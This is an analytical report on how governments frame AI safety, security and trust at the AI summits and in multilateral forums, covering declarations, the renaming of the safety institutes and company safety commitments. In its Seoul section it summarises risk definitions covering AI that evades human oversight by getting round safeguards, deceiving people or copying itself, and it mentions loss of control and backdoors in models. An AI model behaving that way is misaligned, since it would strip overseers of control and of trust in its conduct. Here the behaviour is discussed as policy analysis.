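# How national governments frame AI security and trust in summits and multilateral talks

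## What governments mean by AI safety, security and trust, and where they negotiate it

Since 2023, governments have negotiated texts on artificial intelligence at a series of international summits and in the United Nations, the G7 and the G20. Most of these texts are declarations, which create no legal duty. A government that "endorses" one makes at most a political promise. The words "safety", "security" and "trust" recur in the declarations, but governments do not use them consistently. The choice of word helps determine which risks officials discuss, which ministry sends the officials, and whether anyone raises the use of AI by armed forces. Political scientists call this framing, which means choosing words and categories that determine what counts as the problem, who needs protection and who should act.

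### One attack, three descriptions

Suppose an intruder asks a publicly available AI model to help break into a hospital's network. The model picks out a flaw and writes the code to exploit it. The network goes down, surgeons cancel operations and ambulances drive to other towns.

A technology minister could call this a safety failure and blame the company for releasing a model that helped. The remedy would then be testing before release and better safeguards. Responsibility would fall to the developer and, where a country has one, its AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

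An interior minister would more likely call the same event a security threat. Attention then moves to the intruder. Police and the national cyber agency take the lead, hospitals harden their networks, and the government looks for ways to keep hostile actors from getting capable models. If the intruder worked for a foreign state, the defence ministry will want to be involved too.

The health minister may worry most that, the following week, doctors and patients will stop relying on AI tools that had no part in the attack. This is a loss of trust, which governments can remedy with standards, certification and disclosure or, more easily, with reassurance.

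All three ministers have described the event correctly, but they would send different people to a summit and ask for different sentences in the declaration.

### Safety and security

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined both terms while acknowledging that people dispute them. It defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, at any scale from one person to the world. AI security was much narrower and meant protecting AI models and systems from attackers who would disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. By these definitions, the hospital attack is a matter of AI safety but not AI security, because the intruder attacked an ordinary network and used AI only as a tool. It would have been a matter of AI security if the intruder had stolen the model or tampered with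 the hospital's own diagnostic system.

Fifteen months later, in February 2025, the UK government used "security" differently. Its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. "Security" now covered threats to the country and its citizens, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The hospital attack is one such threat. "AI security" therefore has two senses, protecting AI systems from attack and protecting a country from threats that AI enables, and readers have to check which one a text uses. Two weeks after the renaming, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported universal agreement among experts that AI security means protecting models, the sense the UK government had just moved away from.

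The AI Security Institute's stated priorities narrowed when it took its new name in 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute's 2023 plans partly support them, since they put misuse for cybercrime and weapons at the head of its testing priorities and included drawing on the defence and national security community. But the 2023 priorities also included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, while the 2025 announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement also brought in new partners, with the Home Office joining a team on criminal misuse and the defence ministry's science laboratory helping to assess frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*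 (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" and noted that Chinese has one word for both safety and security. The institute has also moved from the science and technology ministry to the Cabinet Office.

Researchers have tried to separate the two terms more clearly. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), safety concerns systems that fail without anyone intending it, and security concerns adversaries who intend harm. Safety therefore calls for testing before deployment, and security for cybersecurity standards and incident response. The distinction works well for a self-driving car that runs a red light or a thief who copies a model, but badly for the hospital, where the intruder meant harm but nobody meant the safeguards to fail. The paper concedes that misuse is hard to classify.

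A second proposal distinguishes safety from security by who sets the standard. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) defines safety by how much risk a society will tolerate, across the whole system and the people who use it, and security by whether anyone has broken a policy that the system's owner wrote. A developer might enforce its own rules perfectly and still leave hospitals with a risk that the public would reject. The paper concludes that most of what companies and laws now call safety is really security, and it describes the British renaming as an open admission of the shift. This conclusion depends on the paper's definitions, which differ from the UK government's in both years. Readers of any declaration can still usefully ask whose judgement of safety governments have in mind when they promise "safe" AI.

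Delegations can also disagree about what "safety" means, so two that both ask for more of it can want different things. Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, describes two camps. One is concerned with unlikely but catastrophic events, such as people losing control of a very capable system. The other, which includes many civil society organisations and governments of the Global South, is concerned with harm that people already suffer, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and insecure work.

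### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's state of mind, while trustworthiness is a property of the system and the people who run it. Sengupta ties trust to users' perceptions and their willingness to rely on AI, and trustworthiness to legal compliance, ethical soundness and robustness. Academic work breaks these conditions down into requirements such as human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. Users can trust a system that is not trustworthy or distrust one that is. In one international survey that Sengupta cites, 66 per cent of respondents used AI with some regularity but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it.

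After the hospital attack, a publicity campaign might restore public trust without making any system more reliable, while an excellent certification scheme might not restore it. A declaration that promises "trusted" AI allows either approach. One that promises "trustworthy" AI at least implies that somebody will state the conditions and check that they are met, but it need not say who.

### The forums

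Sengupta cites a count of more than 50 international initiatives on AI governance by October 2023. One of the few binding results is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in 2024. The forums below produce non-binding political texts, and they differ most in who can take part and whether they discuss military AI.

| Forum | Host | Membership | Military use in scope? |
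|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | A different government each time: UK (2023), South Korea (2024), France (2025), India (2026), Switzerland (June 2027), United Arab Emirates (2028) | None fixed; the host invites | Largely not; the main declarations concern civilian AI |
| REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) | Netherlands (2023), South Korea (2024), Spain (2026) | None fixed; governments choose whether to endorse | Yes, it is the whole subject |
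| United Nations | The UN itself, chiefly in New York and Geneva | All 193 member states | Yes, on a separate track from civilian AI |
| G7 | Rotating presidency; France in 2026 | Seven advanced economies and the EU | Largely not; its main AI texts address developers of advanced systems |
| G20 | Rotating presidency; United States in 2026 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Largely not; it is an economic forum |
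| China's forums | China | An international conference in Shanghai, a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization and, in 2026, the Asia-Pacific group APEC | Largely not |

The AI summit series has no charter or secretariat of its own, but *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a move from ad hoc gatherings to a recurring process. Hosts now come forward years ahead. The National (2026), for example, reported that the United Arab Emirates would host the 2028 summit. The calendar has also become crowded. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists a G7 summit, the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the run-up to China's Shanghai conference within roughly six weeks of 2026. Small foreign ministries presumably struggle to staff all of these meetings.

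Some governments also learn each other's positions through "Track 2" talks, in which academics and former officials discuss what serving diplomats cannot say in public. These talks do not produce declarations.

### How a text comes about

At a summit, the host's officials write a draft, send it to the invited governments for comment, and revise it. Governments then decide whether to endorse the revised text.

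For European governments, most of the bargaining over the wording of the 2026 New Delhi declaration was probably finished more than a week before the leaders met. On 10 February, officials of EU member states received the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from India already labelled "revised". Three days later the Council circulated the text again, with the wording unchanged and a blank list for the endorsing countries. The Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), an entry in its register of EU documents, records that the member states' ambassadors were to decide at their meeting of 18 February on approving this "non-binding instrument" by written procedure, that is, without a face-to-face debate. The European Commission then endorsed the declaration for the EU.

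The list of endorsers can keep growing after a summit ends. The National's early count for New Delhi was 86 countries, while Sengupta's count in March was 92, including international organisations. A figure for "signatories" therefore needs a date and a note on whether it includes organisations as well as countries.

The UN works differently because its members have rules of procedure. One or more states sponsor a draft, consult other delegations and decide who may join them as co-sponsors. The General Assembly then adopts the text by consensus or by vote, with each member having one vote. According to UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a training handbook for diplomats, Assembly resolutions are recommendations to member states. The handbook also reprints a rule that requires a two-thirds majority for recommendations on maintaining international peace and security,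 while most others need a simple majority. Classifying a subject as "security" in that sense can therefore raise the number of votes a sponsor needs.

Sponsors can also set a resolution's scope in its opening paragraphs. The United States introduced the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which passed without a vote, according to the United Nations. The preamble, available in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, limits this phrase from the title to systems "in the non-military domain".

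### Commit, recognise, take note

Declarations are not legally binding, so their weight depends largely on their verbs. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which researchers in Toronto use to check whether G7 and G20 members keep their commitments, sorts these verbs. "Commit", "agree", "pledge" and "endorse" normally mark a commitment, while "welcome", "note" and "recognize the importance" do not, and "support" and "encourage" depend on context. A commitment must also be distinct, precise, directed at the future and binding on the members themselves, so "we will" counts but "they should" does not.

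"Take note of" is weaker still. The UN General Assembly formally decided in September 2001, in *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”*, that the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The decision governs only UN documents, but the phrase is just as useful at a summit, where it lets a host mention a project it favours and lets governments with doubts about the project still endorse the declaration.

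India's draft of February 2026 contained all three grades. Participants would "take note of" a charter on access to AI, "recognize the importance of security in AI systems", and "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". The last phrase sounds the firmest but promises hardly anything. The Toronto manual leaves out general aspirations, and it ranks "remain committed" as a weak verb because the phrase adds no new promise. A government can therefore endorse a declaration without committing itself to anything.

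Whether strong verbs lead to more action is less certain. The manual reports that G7 members complied with 78 per cent of the strongly worded commitments it assessed from 1996, and 60 per cent of the weakly worded ones. For 2025 it gives 78 and 35 per cent, but its method halves the score of every weak commitment before averaging. Without the halving, the second figure is about 70 per cent. With about twenty commitments assessed in each year, these figures are modest evidence that members comply more with strongly worded commitments.

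### Comparing the cases

Texts this varied need the same questions put to each of them. Five will do:

1. What is protected: people, a country, the AI systems themselves, public confidence, a market?
2. From what: accident, misuse, a hostile state, loss of control, exclusion from the technology?
3. By what remedy: testing, standards, policing, export controls, investment?
4. Who must act: developers, regulators, armed forces, all states?
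5. What is left out?

Omissions take the most work to identify, because the reader has to compare the text with something else, such as an earlier draft, a previous summit or the host's own announcements. In the hospital case, the security description leaves out whether the company should have released the model at all, and the safety description barely covers the hospital's outdated network.

A second set of questions concerns consultation. Hosts often announce that they have asked companies, researchers and civil society for their views, a practice known as multi-stakeholder consultation. To judge whether it mattered, it helps to know whether the host consulted defence ministries and critics as well as companies, whether it did so before officials wrote the draft, when the scope was still open, and what changed in the text as a result. A host can consult widely and receive hundreds of submissions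 without changing the text. Sengupta reports that civil society organisations complain that AI policy processes are often opaque, dominated by states and without clear rules for taking part.

The third test is the hardest to apply because drafts are rarely public. The EU copies of the New Delhi draft were marked to restrict their circulation. TIME reported that in New Delhi, India's technology minister was predicting at least 70 signatories while outsiders knew little more about the declaration than one line quoted in an EU press release.

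The account the public gets is usually the host's own. Before the first summit, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed four workshops with outside bodies. The government promised that the results would feed into the planning. It also chose the partners, set the scope of the summit and promised to publish the summary. Its critics have interests too. Sengupta wrote for two organisations that campaign for wider participation in these talks.

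Comparing two drafts can show that a sentence changed, but it does not prove that a particular submission caused the change. If a sentence stayed the same, that also proves little about the influence of defence ministries, because they can settle their government's position before the host's first draft arrives.

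## Bletchley Park and Seoul: the safety of the most advanced models

The first AI summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, Britain's main codebreaking centre in the Second World War. The UK government called it a safety summit and limited it to frontier AI. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Later hosts inherited from these meetings two declarations, a set of promises by companies, an international scientific report and several government institutes, two of which have since changed their names.

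### Why the UK chose a narrow subject

In 2018, years before ChatGPT, a House of Lords committee suggested that London host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025). Politicians then worried mostly about biased algorithms, privacy and the dominance of a few technology companies. The committee thought many of the larger hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality".

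In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The same month all three met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and argued that the UK could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. The companies therefore helped bring about a summit on their own products. Some critics suspected that they also chose its scope, but that is less clear.

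In a guide for participants, the UK government said the summit would concentrate on two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, where somebody uses a model to help with a biological attack, a cyber-attack or interference with a critical system. The second was loss of control, where an advanced system departs from the values and intentions that people meant it to follow. Officials argued that these risks were urgent because models were improving quickly and unpredictably. They wrote that misinformation, bias and mass automation also mattered, but that national governments and bodies such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were already addressing them. They also wanted a small meeting of about 100 people. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reported a speech in which Sunak said that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but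 that the consequences would be very serious if it materialised.

The claim that everyday harms were being handled well elsewhere was weakest in Britain. A week after the summit, Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, noted that the government had promised legislation requiring regulators to heed its AI principles, then left it out of that year's programme of bills. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, replied that the government should understand the risks before it legislated. The exchange appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), a copy of the official Commons record.

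### What the declaration covers

The governments at Bletchley adopted much the same scope. The UK government's official text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines the "frontier" as general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best models of the time. It also includes some narrow systems, built for a single task, whose capabilities could cause harm.

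This definition has no numerical threshold. During the same period, EU legislators were working on one that did, for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of the computing used in training. Companies can check in advance whether they meet a numerical threshold, but it becomes outdated as the technology improves. The Bletchley wording stays relevant longer but would be much harder to enforce, though this hardly mattered because the text had no legal force.

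The declaration traces the risks to intentional misuse and to unintended problems of control, where a system fails to follow human intent. Governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems that might amplify disinformation. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and were to test and evaluate their systems. Governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies that could differ from country to country, but they set no deadline and created no body to check compliance.

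The Bletchley Declaration covers everyday harms in one paragraph. Donelan told the Commons that the countries had "agreed on" human rights, transparency, fairness, bias mitigation and several other matters. The declaration's wording is looser. Governments welcomed "the recognition that" these matters need to be addressed and called addressing them urgent, but they did not agree on what fairness requires.

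Participants at the summit raised several stronger ideas that were not included in the declaration. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists them as matters for later meetings. Multiple participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that developers should sometimes have to prove a model safe before releasing it, that governments should test models during training, and that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch.

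### China and the armed forces

The UK invited China, and hawks in the governing Conservative Party objected. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, but did not know whether Beijing would accept. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, argued publicly in an article reported by PoliticsHome that the conversation had to include countries "with whom we have profound differences". Donelan later told MPs that no serious discussion could leave out the world's second-ranked country in AI. China sent a delegation and endorsed the declaration, along with 27 other countries and the EU.

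The next day's agreement does not name China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. In the declaration, the word "security" occurs only in "food security" and as part of "cybersecurity", while the testing statement refers repeatedly to "national security" risks and mentions future work with governments that have "aligned interests". So a smaller group of mostly allied governments had already agreed a security text at the first safety summit.

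Neither text deals with military use. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, had predicted this in August in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023). He saw little hope of consensus on military AI because UN talks on autonomous weapons had stalled, partly because of British objections. He also expected the subject to be dropped from the agenda if China attended.

China's presence cannot fully explain why military use was left out, because the testing statement, agreed without China, also omits it. The host's scope explains more, since British officials had defined the problem as misuse by "non-state actors", which excludes armies. Under that definition, a foreign army's cyber unit that used a model to attack a hospital would fall outside the summit's subject, even though a criminal who did the same would fall within it. According to the chair's summary, military use was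 "not the main subject of discussion on either day". The UK and others simply noted the risk and welcomed the separate REAIM summit held in The Hague that February.

Security officials did help prepare the summit. Donelan told MPs that scientists and "our national security teams" had produced the government's paper on frontier risks. The UK government (2023) published the paper to inform the discussions, after an expert panel had reviewed it, and said that it did not represent official policy. Security officials thus contributed advice about threats from others, but the summit did not cover the armed forces' own use of AI.

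### Who was consulted, and when

The UK published the summit's five objectives on 4 September 2023, and three of them explicitly concerned frontier AI. Around the same time, Clifford and a colleague, Jonathan Black, opened talks with other countries and leading AI companies, and Donelan held a roundtable with civil society groups. The first of four official workshops took place at the Alan Turing Institute on 11 October, five weeks after the objectives were published. By then, the scope had already been decided, so any objections to it came too late to inform that decision.

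The day before the summit opened, the UK government published a summary of the preparations, reporting 24 events and contact with hundreds of people and organisations. Participants broadly agreed that the chosen risks deserved attention, and they also raised deepfakes, discrimination, lost jobs and autonomous weapons. The summary included a warning that it represented neither a consensus nor government policy.

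Two later decisions match what participants had asked for. They wanted a synthesis of the world's evidence on AI risk, and the summit agreed to commission one. They also raised bias and disinformation, and the government promised that its new AI Safety Institute would study both. The consultation may have contributed to these decisions, but the match is weak evidence of this because the government wrote the account of what participants said and could choose which views to report.

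At the UK government's request, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their safety policies on 27 October. The testing statement lists nine companies alongside the governments, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one. Civil society representatives attended the second day's meeting, but the statement does not name them as parties.

More than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners protested against the summit in an open letter on 30 October. Cantwell-Corn (2023) published it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* for the coordinating groups, Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories, who included Amnesty International and Mozilla, wrote that "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised by the Summit". They objected that the meeting was closed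 and the involvement of civil society "selective and limited". They also complained that governments were discussing the remote risks of systems built by the companies attending, while people were already losing jobs to algorithmic decisions and facing discredited predictive policing.

The government had answered much of this in Parliament four days earlier. Baroness O'Grady, a former head of the TUC, had asked whether the summit would cover risks to workers and whether ministers would invite the TUC. The minister, Viscount Camrose, replied that the summit was "not focused on AI’s impact on the labour market" but that the government took such risks extremely seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Employment*, 2023). He thanked trade unions for their engagement but did not say whether the TUC would be invited.

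After the summit, Donelan gave a similar answer to an MP who asked why the creative industries had been shut out. She said the meeting had lasted only two days and had a strategic subject, so "not everybody could be engaged and attend", and ministers had held separate roundtables instead. When a Scottish National Party MP complained that the UK's devolved governments had also been excluded, Donelan replied that AI was not a devolved matter.

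These answers respond reasonably well to the complaint about access, since about 150 people attended and no two-day meeting could include everyone. They are much weaker on the complaint about subject matter, because a roundtable on the creative industries could not put copyright on an agenda limited to frontier safety. The critics' best point was that this limit also determined whose expertise counted.

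### A testing agreement and a scientific report

Donelan called the testing agreement "truly a game changer", but its terms were modest. Governments recognised their "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release, and planned to invest in the capacity to do so. Companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. When Labour's Matt Rodda asked what would happen if a company stopped cooperating, Donelan named no mechanism for dealing with that.

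In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had promised the British institute access to their models before release had yet to provide it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described a better experience, saying that when the company opened a model to the institute, the institute's staff were "instantly running large-scale tests".

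The scientific report has lasted longer. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair its writing group, with support from other academics and advice from a panel of representatives from the participating countries. This was the most substantial role that either summit gave to independent researchers. The group published an interim version in time for Seoul and the full International AI Safety Report in 2025. When the British government renamed its institute that February, it cited the report as grounds for continuing to study dangers that come from AI models themselves.

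### Seoul adds two goals

At Seoul, President Yoon Suk-yeol proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as three values for AI (MLex, *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI*, 2024). The leaders adopted them as "interrelated goals". Bletchley's text had already mentioned economic growth and the digital divide, but as secondary topics. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as a move from the safety of advanced AI to advanced AI "plus opportunities".

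The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three government documents and shows that different groups of governments endorsed different texts.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Was China included? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes |
| Safety testing statement, 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and nine companies | No |
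| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, later more | One Chinese company, Zhipu AI |

The leaders' group at Seoul was the same group that had agreed on testing at Bletchley: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. Their declaration promised to promote "democratic values", a phrase that does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration. The phrase might have discouraged China from joining, but it does not explain China's absence from the ministers' statement, which does not use it. The ministers' list also omits Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and adds Mexico and New Zealand.

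Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to the goal of safety, but the ministers' statement still gives safety the most space, with six paragraphs to innovation's four and inclusivity's three. It also describes severe risks much more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration. Under the statement, a model would pose such a risk if it could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

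Under innovation, the ministers supported easier access to AI resources for small firms and universities, better public services and more efficient chips. Under inclusivity, they addressed education, joint research with developing countries, and linguistic and cultural diversity. These passages gave countries without a frontier AI developer more to do than endorse others' safety tests, but they contain few duties because the ministers mostly "recognize", "encourage" and "seek".

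The wording about security also changed at Seoul. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appears throughout, and ministers wrote of "AI safety and security" as a single field. Military use remained outside the summit's scope. When ministers accepted a role in managing frontier risks, they limited it to models that are "commercially or publicly available", which, read literally, excludes a system that an army builds and keeps for itself. South Korea took up military AI later that year at a separate summit in Seoul, REAIM.

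### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the most specific product of either summit. The British and South Korean governments announced them on behalf of 16 companies, but no government signed them, and the leaders' declaration only "notes" them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the original signatories, including the main American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China.

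Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The promised procedure ran as follows:

1. Assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how the company chose them, and give examples.
3. Monitor how close the model comes to a threshold, and say which safeguards would keep it below.
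4. If no safeguard can do so, do not develop or deploy the model at all.

The last step is a strong promise, but its strength depends on the second step, because a company that sets a high or vague threshold may never have to stop. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", should help to set it. But each company still set its own thresholds and assessed its own models, so the commitments did not end governments' reliance on developers "marking their own homework", which Sunak had argued against before Bletchley.

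The number of companies that complied is harder to determine than the number that signed. The text names no body to check compliance. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, days before the deadline, but its update history does not track which signatories met the commitments. Counting published frameworks would overstate compliance, since a company can publish one without usable thresholds.

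The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of company policies from November 2025, found that Anthropic had not explained how it defined certain thresholds and had called itself "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". The company shared its list of worrying chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities only with selected bodies such as the AI Safety Institute. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its standards are demanding. The commitments also let a company withhold details whose publication would increase risk, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a threshold is missing or justifiably secret, even at a company that took the exercise seriously.

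### The institutes change their names

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley by converting an existing government taskforce, and the US set up its own at about the same time. At Seoul, the leaders' group said it aimed to link such institutes in an international network. The UK government said members would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor safety incidents. Within about a year of that announcement, the UK and US governments had both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

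The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, just after declining to endorse the Paris declaration. Peter Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. In a letter to the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications and matches what the public expects of such a body. He added that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly been rising for 18 months. In a written statement to Parliament, headed AI Security Institute, the government went further and described these risks as "the priorities they have always focussed on".

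Some of the institute's work did change. In addition to setting up the new team on criminal misuse, it was to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", an instruction from Kyle that widened the range of developers under scrutiny. Kyle pointed to other programmes in the technology ministry, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, as the place for work on bias.

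Critics read the new name as a change of direction. Meyer (2025) took that view in the headline *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, saw the government "pivoting away from ‘safety’ towards ‘national security’" (UKAuthority, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected to the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, which it took as a sign of growing interest in using frontier AI for defence. That goes beyond what the government announced. In his letter, Kyle describes the laboratory's role as helping to assess the "dual-use" (civilian and military) abilities of advanced models, though an army would also be interested in the results.

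Adopting "security" in the institute's name changed little of the agenda set at the Bletchley summit, but it did narrow the institute's original remit. The summit's two main subjects were misuse and loss of control, and the renamed institute kept both. Kyle wrote in his letter that risks may come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them. However, the institute dropped its founding promise to cover bias, which was the part of its remit closest to the open letter's concerns.

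The United States made a sharper change in June 2025, when the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stayed within the national standards agency. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

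National security nevertheless dominates the new mandate. CAISI is to be industry's main government contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, and its evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and works with the defence department and the intelligence agencies. Its diplomatic task is to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help secure "US dominance of international AI standards". Lutnick's statement does not mention loss of control, which the British ministers had taken care to keep.

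Observers also disagreed about this renaming. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, saw "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competition. The testing of dangerous capabilities supports MacKenzie's view. Carvao has the better case on the mandate as a whole, because promoting American standards abroad and resisting other countries' rules are trade policy and have little to do with whether a model is safe.

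In late 2025, the international network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the members' technical work and contains neither "safety" nor "security". By then, the British and American members had already dropped "safety" from their own names, and each had chosen a different replacement.

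## Paris 2025: trust as one of five themes, and two refusals

France hosted the third summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. At Seoul, safety had still taken up the most space of the three goals. France dropped "safety" from the title, calling the meeting the AI Action Summit, and made safety part of one of five themes. Sixty-two countries endorsed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom, where most of the leading developers are based, refused.

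### From safety to action

About 150 people had attended Bletchley. More than 1,000 people from more than 100 countries came to Paris, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The French organisers divided the work into five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

In a background text of 7 February, republished by IEU Monitoring (2025), the French presidency said it wanted the summit to answer three questions: how to spread AI to every country, how to leave nobody behind while preserving freedoms, and how to keep the technology in the service of society and humanist values. Preventing serious harm was not among them, though the presidency mentioned risk just afterwards as something to contain "in a context of shared trust" while countries seized the opportunities.

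France had commercial reasons for this optimism. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. EPC's *The Paris Summit*, a critical commentary from a Brussels think tank, calls his wider ambitions "commendable" but describes the summit as an attempt to reposition Europe as a leader in AI. CSIS noted that Macron described the European approach in terms of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, whereas EU policy since 2020 had rested on fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness.

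### What the trust theme contained

Guillaume Poupard, a former head of France's cybersecurity agency, led the trust theme. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, "safety and security are central to trust", and trust is a prerequisite for AI that serves the public interest. The French scheme thus treated safety as a means of getting people to accept and use AI, whereas governments at Bletchley had treated it as an end in itself.

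The theme still had a substantial programme, which covered AI's effect on cybersecurity and the serious risks of malicious use. The organisers planned to measure the real damage from information manipulation and to show how AI could help counter it. They also promised discussions of ethics and discrimination, and a review of the safety commitments companies had made at earlier summits. More than 20 governments, the European Commission, the main international organisations, some 50 civil society groups and about 30 companies took part. The press kit's outline of the theme does not mention loss of control, which had been half of Bletchley's subject.

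Three weeks before the summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wrote in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that safety was still "a core component" of the event because the trust theme included it. They wanted companies to report publicly on the safety frameworks promised in Seoul. Many companies published frameworks on time, but CSIS reports that none presented one at the summit and that they used the stage to show new products. Heads of government at the summit therefore did not hear the review that the press kit had promised.

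### The statement

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* is about two pages long. It differs greatly from the Bletchley Declaration on the five questions from the start of this comparison.

| Question | Answer in the Paris statement |
|---|---|
| What is protected? | People and the planet, developing countries, human rights, workers, consumers, linguistic diversity, intellectual property |
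| From what? | Digital divides, market concentration, AI's energy use, disruption at work, damage to the integrity of information |
| By what remedy? | A platform and incubator for public interest AI, an observatory on energy, a network of observatories on jobs, a dialogue at the UN |
| Who must act? | Governments and the founders of the new initiatives; developers receive no new duties |
| What is left out? | Misuse for weapons or cyber-attacks, loss of control, thresholds for severe risk, national security, military use |

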